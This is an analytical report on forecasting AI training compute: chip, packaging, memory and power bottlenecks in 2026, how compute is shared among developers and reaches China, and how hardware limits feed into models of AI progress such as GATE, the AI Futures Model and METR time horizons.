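Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* describes CoWoS packaging as a primary constraint in 2026. Chiam and colleagues disagreed in March, calling packaging tight but easing. They argued that TSMC builds only enough packaging capacity for the 3 nm wafers it expects to have. If so, packaging lines could be almost full without limiting chip output, because extra lines would have few additional wafers to process.

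TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* also found that packaging supply was loosening in the first half of the year. In October, TSMC promised enough CoWoS capacity to meet demand, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Intel and outside contractors also offer alternatives, so packaging is the chip input least likely to be the limit, though it could become the limit again if wafer supply grew faster than TSMC expects.

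#### Power

TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026) argued in February that chips would be a tighter limit than energy throughout the year. If power were the main limit, chips would be piling up in storage, or operators would be running them below their normal power. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's large cloud customers instead got their first Vera Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation.

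TSMC also looked for signs of a power shortage by sending teams to the United States to see how data-centre construction and power supply were progressing. Wei said that cloud companies were ready for more chips (UDN, *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量*, 2026). Nvidia and TSMC both benefit when people believe that customers are ready, and their evidence comes from the largest customers, which had the most time and money to prepare. Allianz found that half of planned American capacity was late or cancelled, which suggests that other buyers were less ready.

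Rental prices don't show which input binds. Chiam and colleagues report that the price of renting Hopper chips on demand was rising in March, although the chips were almost two generations old. A shortage of new chips would push up rental prices, but so would a shortage of data centres with power to run them.

The evidence suggests that power delayed particular projects in 2026, while chip supply limited the world's total computing capacity. Analysts would have reason to reconsider this conclusion if chip deliveries kept growing while start-up times lengthened.

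#### Logic and memory

The case that logic is the binding input rests on TSMC's 3 nm process. Chiam and colleagues expected its lines to run above 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, as TSMC moved some steps to other factories to get more wafers out. An additional 3 nm factory in Tainan won't start production until the first half of 2028. In October, Wei said the gap between supply and demand for AI chips was still large, according to UDN's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026).

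The case for memory as the binding input is at least as strong. Memory prices have risen far more than wafer prices, suppliers have sold out years ahead, and Nvidia attributes most of the latest increase in its supply commitments to memory contracts. Nvidia's possible redesign of Rubin Ultra is especially strong evidence, because a designer has little reason to accept a weaker chip if it can get enough memory. TrendForce expects HBM output to grow 50–60% in 2027, but even that may not meet demand.

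In March, Chiam and colleagues ranked logic as the tighter limit, followed by memory. By November, the two seem to have been nearly equally tight, and which one was tighter may have differed between companies. Nvidia reserved its memory early and may need wafers more, while a designer that ordered memory late may have wafers but no memory.

When two limits are this close, raising only one of them adds little to chip output. Nvidia indicated in August that supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand the next year (Martin, 2026, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*). To close that gap, its suppliers would need to provide both more wafers and more memory, unless Nvidia puts less memory in each chip.

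## From world supply to one developer

Nobody trains a model on all the world's chips. The roughly 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 could together have performed 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 145 days, which is close to the on-trend training run for 2030. But many companies share those chips, and each company also needs them for work other than training. A forecaster therefore has to divide the world total twice, once among developers and once among each developer's uses:

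training compute = world stock × developer's share × share used for the run × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a single run uses 20 million H100e. At 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second each and 40% utilisation, they perform 1.6 × 10²² FLOP per second. They would need 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days, to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The developer's share of world compute and the fraction of that share it puts into one run can change the result far more than the length of the run does. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. A quarter of that, or 440,000 H100e, would have performed 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a 145-day run. All the world's operating AI chips could have performed 36 times as much in the same time.

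### Owning chips and using them

The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, so it attributes most of the world's AI compute to a few large companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Google alone owns about a quarter of it, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, but it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), so counts of compute by owner and by user may move closer together.

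To estimate how large a model a developer can train, a forecaster needs to know how many chips that developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives this count for five American developers. The table also includes 2024 estimates from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX bought.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth |
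|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.0× |
| Total | 1.46 million | 6.13 million | | 4.2× |

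Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that five frontier labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest runs smaller developers' models, openly released models, and systems that recommend posts or choose advertisements, among other things.

The conclusion depends on how long chips take to install. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million were operating, and the five used 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, only 12 million were operating, and the table's total is 51% of them. But the longer delay would also leave Google and Meta with fewer working chips. Adjusting their labs' estimates accordingly lowers the total to about 5.7 million H100e, or 47%, so the finding still holds, though narrowly.

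Adding the owner and user counts together would count the same chips twice. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e. The deal moved chips from SpaceXAI's user count to Anthropic's without changing SpaceX's ownership or the world total.

### How the estimates of use are made

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It gave the figures as electrical power, which rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert this into computing power, Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold, after a delay for installation. A separate estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, is 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table. For 2024, the two methods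 give estimates that differ by about a third.

The power figure probably covers only computing equipment. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that it covers whole sites, including cooling. In that case, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e.

The evidence for Anthropic's figure is weaker. It comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Both ratios could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, which provides a partial check on the 1.4 GW figure.

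For Google DeepMind, the calculation starts from everything Google owns. Of about 5 million H100e, some 69% were operating. Google has said that half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other:

3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The 35% and 57% are mostly guesswork, which is why DeepMind's interval is so wide. Meta's estimate has the same weakness, since Meta doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between its AI lab and its recommendation systems. SpaceXAI's estimate is the most reliable, because most of its chips are in two well-documented data centres.

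The estimates also count some rented chips for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to run its models for their customers, so the estimates include them in its total. Microsoft also ran OpenAI's models for its customers, but OpenAI did not pay for those chips, so the table omits them. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

### How far one developer can outgrow the world

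A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's for as long as its share rises:

developer's growth = world growth × growth in its share

In the example below, the world stock starts at 100 units and grows 2.5-fold a year. One developer's share rises from 5% to 20% over three years and then stays there. No chips are retired.

| Year | World stock | Developer's share | Developer's stock | Developer's growth | Share of the year's new chips |
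|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5% | 5 | | |
| 1 | 250 | 8% | 20 | 4.0× | 10% |
| 2 | 625 | 13% | 79 | 4.0× | 16% |
| 3 | 1,563 | 20% | 313 | 4.0× | 25% |
| 4 | 3,906 | 20% | 781 | 2.5× | 20% |

The developer quadruples its compute each year for three years, although the world's supply grows much more slowly. It only needs a rising share of the new chips to do this and doesn't have to take any from others, whose stock also more than doubles each year. When its share stops rising, its growth immediately drops to the world's rate.

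If the developer tried to keep quadrupling its compute, it would need 32% of the world's compute in year 4, 50% in year 5 and 80% in year 6. In year 6 it would have to take nearly every new chip made. Starting from 5%, concentration could therefore add to growth for at most six years.

Several developers are trying to do this at once, so the limit should come sooner. The five in Epoch AI's table had compute equal to about 22% of all chips sold by the end of 2024 and 31% a year later. If their share kept growing by the same proportion each year, it would reach about 83% at the end of 2028, and they would need around 95% of the chips added that year. In a similar illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the world, and reach about 80% within five years. Both calculations extend very short trends, but they suggest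 this source of growth will run out around the end of the decade or earlier.

*AI 2027* also relies on compute becoming more concentrated. Dean assumed that the leading company's share would grow about 1.5-fold a year, which turns world growth of 2.25-fold into 3.4-fold for the leader. OpenAI's share did grow at about that rate in 2025, when its compute grew 4.5-fold and the world's tripled. By the end of 2027, Dean's forecast gives OpenAI 20% of the world's compute, Google's advanced AI work 16%, xAI 12% and Anthropic 11%. To reach 16%, Google would have to devote 90% of its compute to advanced AI work, up from 30% in 2024. Its total would grow so much that the compute left for its other products would still increase, from about 1.2 million to 1.8 million H100e.

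A lack of money could limit a developer's computing power before chip supply does. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. Developers also pay high prices for capacity they need quickly. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 an hour per H100e, compared with the $1.20 to $1.50 it assumes Meta paid in 2025.

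Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and rent it computing power, but they also compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. They have their own uses for their chips and could decide to keep more of them.

Once the leading developers' shares of world compute stop rising, their compute can quadruple each year only if world compute does too. Epoch AI calculates that spending on AI chips and data centres would then have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

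### How much goes into one training run

Forecasters disagree even more about the second division, the share of a developer's computing power that goes to training. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumed that the best-supplied company might get 33% of the power available for AI and use 80% of that for one run. *AI 2027* has its leader using only a fifth of its compute for training runs in late 2027, because by then it prefers to use more for experiments and generating training data.

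The table shows how large the world stock would have to be for one run to get 20 million H100e. The dates assume that operating compute grows 2.5-fold a year from 16 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| Assumption | Developer's share | Used for the run | World stock needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | 33% | 80% | 76 million | Autumn 2027 |
| *AI 2027*, late 2027 | 20% | 20% | 500 million | Autumn 2029 |
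| OpenAI's 2025 share, a quarter for the run | 11% | 25% | 727 million | Early 2030 |

With the same chips and the same growth, the allocation assumptions alone move the date by more than two years.

There is little company data on how developers divide their compute. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI come from reported spending. The figures for Anthropic come from its 2026 share prospectus and are partly estimates by Tom's Hardware. Both sets of figures are in dollars, so they may not exactly match how the chips are divided.

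| | Serving users | Training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | About 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 49% | At least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 34% | At least 66% |
| *AI 2027*'s leader, 2026 | 28% | 70% |
| *AI 2027*'s leader, late 2027 | 13% | 83% |

At Anthropic, research crowded out paying customers, even though the company's revenue rose 14-fold over the year. The company says that customers want more compute than it has, so it could have served more of them by doing less research.

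Most of the research half doesn't go into final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that experiments and other research took the majority of OpenAI's development compute in 2024. If that was still true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of the company's total. Dean assigned 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 to training runs and only 25% to all other internal work, which seems to overstate training's share. Some of what Dean counts as training could be experiments, which may explain part of the difference.

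The share of a company's chips used for training can be much higher during a run than the annual average of a fifth. A company that trained for 145 days and did no other training that year could use half its chips for those 145 days and still average 20%. But 80% would be hard to reach. OpenAI would have to stop all its other research and take chips away from its users. Even Anthropic, with its larger research share, would probably have to cut its service.

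Actual runs have been smaller still. The largest Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s, about 13% of the compute its AI lab had at the end of 2024. Meta could have used more, since it had a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Developers may also find it awkward to combine all their chips, because a single run normally needs chips that work well together. Anthropic, for example, uses four suppliers' designs. A share of 20–50% during the run therefore seems a better assumption than 80%, unless a developer has a strong reason to suspend its other work.

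### Export controls and Chinese production

National limits add another step to dividing world supply among developers, because a Chinese developer can use only the compute that reaches China or that it can rent abroad. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It also restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports.

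In an accounting model, such controls mainly change who gets the chips. A chip that Nvidia can't sell in China usually goes to another buyer, so the world total falls only if factories have already made chips that nobody else wants, as happened with some H20s.

Chinese production replaces part of the lost imports. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes what it calls a very aggressive scenario, in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even in that scenario, Huawei's chips would provide only 5%, 4% and 2% as much computing power as Nvidia's in those years.

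The first of those numbers, 800,000, matches Epoch AI's best estimate of what Huawei sold in 2025, so it was not so aggressive. The falling percentages also depend on Nvidia's growth. If Huawei makes five times as many chips and its share still drops from 5% to 2%, Nvidia's computing power must grow at least 12-fold in two years, or about 3.5-fold a year. If it grew 2.5-fold a year instead, Huawei would have about 4% in 2027. Better Huawei chips would raise that figure further, but China would still be far behind.

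### Smuggled chips

Some restricted chips reach China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

These chips are already in the world total, because Nvidia recorded a sale when it delivered them to the first buyer. Epoch AI's count of chip owners leaves them out of its Chinese category. To correct the count, an analyst should move them from other owners to the Chinese category.

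Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first starts with chips reported missing, in indictments and by journalists, on their way to legitimate buyers. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90%. Epoch AI discounts the total for false or exaggerated claims, then divides by the share of smuggling it thinks becomes public. The median result is 530,000 H100e.

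Nobody knows the detection rate. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median result implies that roughly 130,000 H100e from the alleged cases actually reached China. With a detection rate of 10%, the total would be 1.3 million, and with 80% it would be about 160,000.

The second method looks at the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal:

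smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through sellers

For 2024, middling values from the ranges are 75 sellers with about 1,600 chips each. If such sellers handled 82% of smuggled chips, the total was about 146,000. The think tank CNAS (2025), whose work this method builds on, also found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied that around 100,000 H100s were for sale, though CNAS warned that the data were probably unreliable. The 100,000 figure counts chips for sale at one date, so it shouldn't be compared directly with a year's sales.

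Across both years, the market method gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the missing-chips method. Averaging makes the final range narrower than either method's, which is reasonable if their errors are independent. But both methods depend heavily on press reports, and some of the same chips may appear in both. If only one method is right, the true number could plausibly be from 180,000 to 2.3 million.

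Trade records provide a rough independent check. China's and Malaysia's figures for server trade in 2024–25 differ by about $3.2 billion, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes as consistent with smuggling. That would buy around 180,000 H100e at the price per H100e in the Supermicro case. Since this is only one route, the figure is consistent with a total in the hundreds of thousands. Procurement records show far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips over about seven months.

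China had an estimated 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, made up of roughly 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic chips plus the median estimate for smuggling. That is only slightly more than OpenAI alone used. No Chinese developer has all of it, and if the largest had 20%, it would have about 370,000 H100e, roughly what OpenAI had a year earlier. Smuggled chips may be especially hard to gather for one run, since one seller described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips, although the biggest schemes moved tens of thousands.

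Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally permit. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes those chips. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how much compute China uses this way unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers.

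## Putting hardware limits into a forecast of AI progress

To turn a hardware forecast into a forecast of AI progress, a forecaster has to assume how fast algorithms improve and how much capability rises as a result. The forecaster must also decide whether hardware only limits progress or whether better AI also increases the supply of hardware.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms let developers get the same result from fewer operations. Forecasters often combine this gain with physical compute:

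effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Forecasters set algorithmic efficiency to 1 in a chosen base year. If developers later need only a third as many operations to match a base-year model, algorithmic efficiency is 3, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to a base-year run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Because the two quantities multiply, so do their growth rates. If physical compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold, and

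years to a thousandfold gain = ln 1,000 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 2.8

If growth in physical compute drops to 2-fold a year, effective compute grows 6-fold a year and the same gain takes 3.9 years. The delay is only 1.1 years because algorithms keep improving at the same rate as before.

That rate is poorly known. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on an economic model of AI, cites studies in which the compute needed for a given result halved every 9 to 16 months, which means efficiency grew 1.7- to 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9- to 37-fold. If algorithmic progress were 2-fold a year, the fall in physical growth would delay the thousandfold gain by 1.7 years instead of 1.1.

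Better algorithms help sooner than better chips because they apply to chips already in place. Suppose the computing power of all installed chips grows from 100 units to 250 in a year. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise effective compute from 250 to 500, while doubling the speed of that year's new chips would raise it only to 400, a gain of 60%.

*GATE* also acknowledges that effective compute, as a single number, does not distinguish between new algorithms that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities and those that make new abilities possible.

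### Three ways to connect the models

| Connection | What the hardware model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Nothing | The most compute available at each date |
| Supply curve | A spending plan | The amount of hardware, its price and its delivery date |
| Feedback loop | Spending and research effort that depend on how good AI has become | The same, which then changes AI and the next round of spending |

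#### A ceiling

The simplest connection takes the smaller of two paths:

compute used = min(compute planned, ceiling)

A hardware ceiling can delay a later milestone without delaying an earlier one. Suppose developers plan to quadruple their compute every year, while the ceiling starts at eight times their present use and doubles every year. Their planned compute reaches the ceiling after three years. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes 2.8 years, so it comes before the ceiling limits growth. A millionfold gain takes 6.6 years, compared with 5.6 years without the ceiling.

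Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* also passes information in one direction. It combines projections of investment, the cost of compute and algorithmic progress, then estimates the probability that the compute needed for transformative AI will be available in a given year.

#### A supply curve

With a fixed ceiling, a developer willing to pay ten times as much gets no more hardware. A supply curve lets higher spending bring more hardware, later and at a higher price:

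hardware added in year t = F(spending committed in year t − L)

F rises with spending but less than proportionally, and L is the lead time, which is longest when suppliers need a new fab.

GATE has a supply curve without the delay. The faster the stock of compute grows, the more each unit costs:

average cost ÷ normal cost = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) ÷ (χax)

Here x is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, a sets how strongly speed affects cost, and χ (chi) sets how steeply costs climb. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2, partly because new fabs take so long to build. With invented values of a = 1 and χ = 3, and treating a year as a single step:

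| Compute added, as a share of the stock | Average cost relative to normal | Total spending, relative to the stock's normal value |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 150% | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 300% | 7 | 21 |

Adding three times as much hardware in a year costs nine times as much. But a buyer with enough money can still get any amount of hardware immediately, which isn't possible with fabs or memory plants.

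#### A feedback loop

In a loop, the spending itself depends on AI. The simplest version works through revenue. If revenue rises with effective compute to the power γ (gamma), and AI companies spend a constant share of it on hardware, then

growth of compute = growth of revenue + growth of compute per dollar

growth of revenue = γ × (growth of compute + growth of algorithms)

These are logarithmic growth rates, which add where the yearly multiples would multiply. Solving for compute gives

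growth of compute = (γ × growth of algorithms + growth of compute per dollar) ÷ (1 − γ)

The table assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and compute per dollar 1.4-fold.

| γ | Revenue gain from tenfold effective compute | Resulting growth of physical compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6-fold | 2.0-fold a year |
| 0.3 | 2.0-fold | 2.6-fold a year |
| 0.4 | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold a year |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 5.9-fold a year |

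Small errors in γ become large errors in compute because revenue from each year's extra hardware buys more hardware the next year. To be realistic, the loop also needs a supply curve, because factories can't expand as fast as revenue and some of the extra money goes into higher prices. In late 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put revenue growth at the leading AI companies at about 4.1-fold a year. If effective compute was growing 12-fold, γ would be 0.57 and physical compute would grow about 9-fold a year, but actual sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold.

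AI can also increase supply by doing research. It might design better chips or speed up their manufacture, which would raise compute per dollar. It might also improve algorithms, which would raise effective compute without new hardware.

### When algorithms need compute too

The 1.1-year delay in the first example assumed that algorithms would keep improving 3-fold a year whatever happened to hardware. But researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of research:

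growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments and k is a constant. Dividing by A^β means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. To keep improving at the same rate, researchers therefore need ever more compute. Over time,

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Suppose experiments get a constant share of all compute. If growth in physical compute falls from 4-fold a year (two doublings) to 2-fold (one doubling), algorithmic progress also halves, from 1.58 doublings a year (3-fold) to 0.79 (about 1.7-fold). Effective compute then grows only 3.5-fold a year, and the thousandfold gain takes 5.6 years, exactly twice as long as before.

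Research also depends on people. One way to include them is to combine compute and labour L in a Cobb-Douglas function:

research input = E^(1−α) × L^α

Whitfill and colleagues take α as 0.67 from earlier work on OpenAI, whose staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If staff growth continues and the equation is scaled to give 3-fold algorithmic progress before the slowdown, the result is in between:

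| What algorithmic progress depends on | Algorithmic growth after the slowdown | Years to a thousandfold gain | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither compute nor labour | 3.0-fold | 3.9 | 1.1 years |
| Compute and labour | 2.2-fold | 4.7 | 1.9 years |
| Compute only | 1.7-fold | 5.6 | 2.8 years |

The last two delays are slightly too long, because algorithmic progress would take some months to slow down. Even so, the same hardware forecast can imply a delay of one year or nearly three, depending on an assumption about research that can't be tested with hardware accounting.

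### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) is an early example of a model with a full feedback loop. Davidson assumes that AI capabilities rise continuously with training compute and better algorithms. In the model, research on algorithms and hardware consists of many tasks, and AI automates more of them as effective compute grows. This speeds up the research, which raises effective compute again.

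Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarises Davidson's main result as a transition of about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. The model represents hardware as total compute and its cost, without separate limits for packaging, memory or electricity. With Davidson's original settings, it gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can. According to AI Futures Project, updating the model for faster growth in compute and algorithms brings the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

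GATE extends the loop to the whole economy. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary investment, AI hardware and research on chips and algorithms to maximise the value of consumption over time. More effective compute automates more work, which raises output and pays for more compute. About 30% of the hardware stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

The share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of effective compute, from a starting level to 100%. In an invented example, AI can do 10% of tasks now and full automation requires a millionfold increase in effective compute, so each tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points. Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by running the finished model for longer on each task. In one of the paper's examples, a 100-fold increase in computation per task has the same effect as a tenfold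 increase in training compute. This relaxes a limit on training but increases the demand for chips to run the models.

GATE also caps computation at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, a physical limit derived from 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. This is about 200 million times what all the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 could do in a year at full speed. If computation grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take about 21 years to reach the cap. Shortages of memory or grid connections could matter much sooner, but GATE includes them only as part of the general rise in costs.

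Epoch AI reports that with default settings, GATE's planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would buy 400 gigawatts of data centres in one year, over ten times the power needed to run every AI chip sold through 2025. GATE's rising costs would reduce this amount, but the model includes no check on whether factories could produce it. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives an even higher figure for optimal investment in 2025, $25 trillion, compared with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to Stargate.

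Spending is so high mainly because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that value would go to AI under full automation. The planner knows this in advance, whereas real investors have to guess and compete. But uncertainty alone doesn't bring spending down to realistic levels. In Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, spending on AI still takes up over a fifth of output when investors are unsure how much work AI can automate.

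GATE's default run also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, a figure that the economics podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* singled out for criticism. According to AI Futures Project, the model reaches AGI in 2034 with median settings. Epoch AI advises against treating the outputs as precise predictions, and the model still needs to be calibrated with real data. It is more useful for studying how the parts of the loop affect one another than for predicting when milestones will occur.

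### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, takes a different approach to hardware. Its forecasters project the leading company's compute separately and feed the result into a model of AI research. In outline:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

research effort = research taste × number of experiments

"Research taste" is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. AI improves it as effective compute grows, and AI that writes code lets researchers run experiments faster. More research effort raises software efficiency, with diminishing returns. In the model, software progress therefore feeds back into itself, while hardware growth follows a path set in advance. AI Futures Project assumes that growth in compute and the human research workforce slows over time because of limits on chips, energy, investment and hiring.

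In December 2025, the new model put its coding milestone five years later than the forecast the group had used for *AI 2027*, partly because of its hardware assumptions. Slower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of those years, and counting the compute needed for experiments accounted for another. Most of the rest came from assuming smaller gains from AI-assisted research.

AI Futures Project's main milestone is now the "automated coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, the group reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

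The August update added revenue as a way to estimate how close AI is to that milestone. The model uses revenue only as a sign of capability, so higher AI revenue doesn't lead companies to buy more chips. The update also kept the compute projections from December, although forecaster Brendan Halstead had come to expect more capital spending.

The largest omission is AI's effect on hardware research and production, which the forecasters adjust for by judgement. In December, Eli Lifland raised his estimate of the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, partly for this reason. Halstead placed random limits of two, five or ten years, or no limit, on a similar transition. Since new fabs take years to build, hardware automation should matter most in the slower scenarios, where Halstead's limits apply. A supply model with explicit lead times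 could replace some of this guesswork.

### Task horizons under slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues ask how a compute slowdown would affect the 50% time horizon, a measure of AI ability. The research organisation METR defines this horizon as the length of software task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

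In their main model, the time horizon follows a power law in effective compute, and experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Training and experiments each get a constant share of a developer's compute. Together these assumptions give

growth of horizon = constant × growth of compute

If compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves, and each doubling takes 14 months instead of seven.

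They could test only the power law. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family use nearly the same algorithms. Horizons rose with roughly the 0.45 power of training compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute would lengthen them about 23-fold. After adjusting for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and training data, a single slope explained 95% of the remaining variation. But two families are a small sample, and gains flattened somewhat among the largest models.

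Whitfill and colleagues base their hardware forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They assume the 2029–2030 growth rate continues after 2030. This moves the forecast for a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown begins.

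If the model includes a growing number of human researchers, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If the model assumes diminishing returns to compute, as the flattening suggests, the delay to a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven. The shape of the power law therefore affects the forecast much more than staff growth does.

The dates depend heavily on the earlier trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and calculated that a one-month horizon was eight doublings away. At the past rate, this would take 4.8 years from o1's release in December 2024. AI Futures Project has since noted a more recent doubling time of about four months. At that pace, eight doublings would take under three years and finish in 2027, before the projected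 compute slowdown, which would then delay only later milestones.

Kokotajlo suspects the faster pace can't last. He thinks it came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good answers. Once reinforcement learning uses most of the training compute, it can grow only as fast as that compute does.

### Will progress slow after 2027?

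The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, where he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He estimated that developers could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They would then have enough compute for roughly another tenfold increase.

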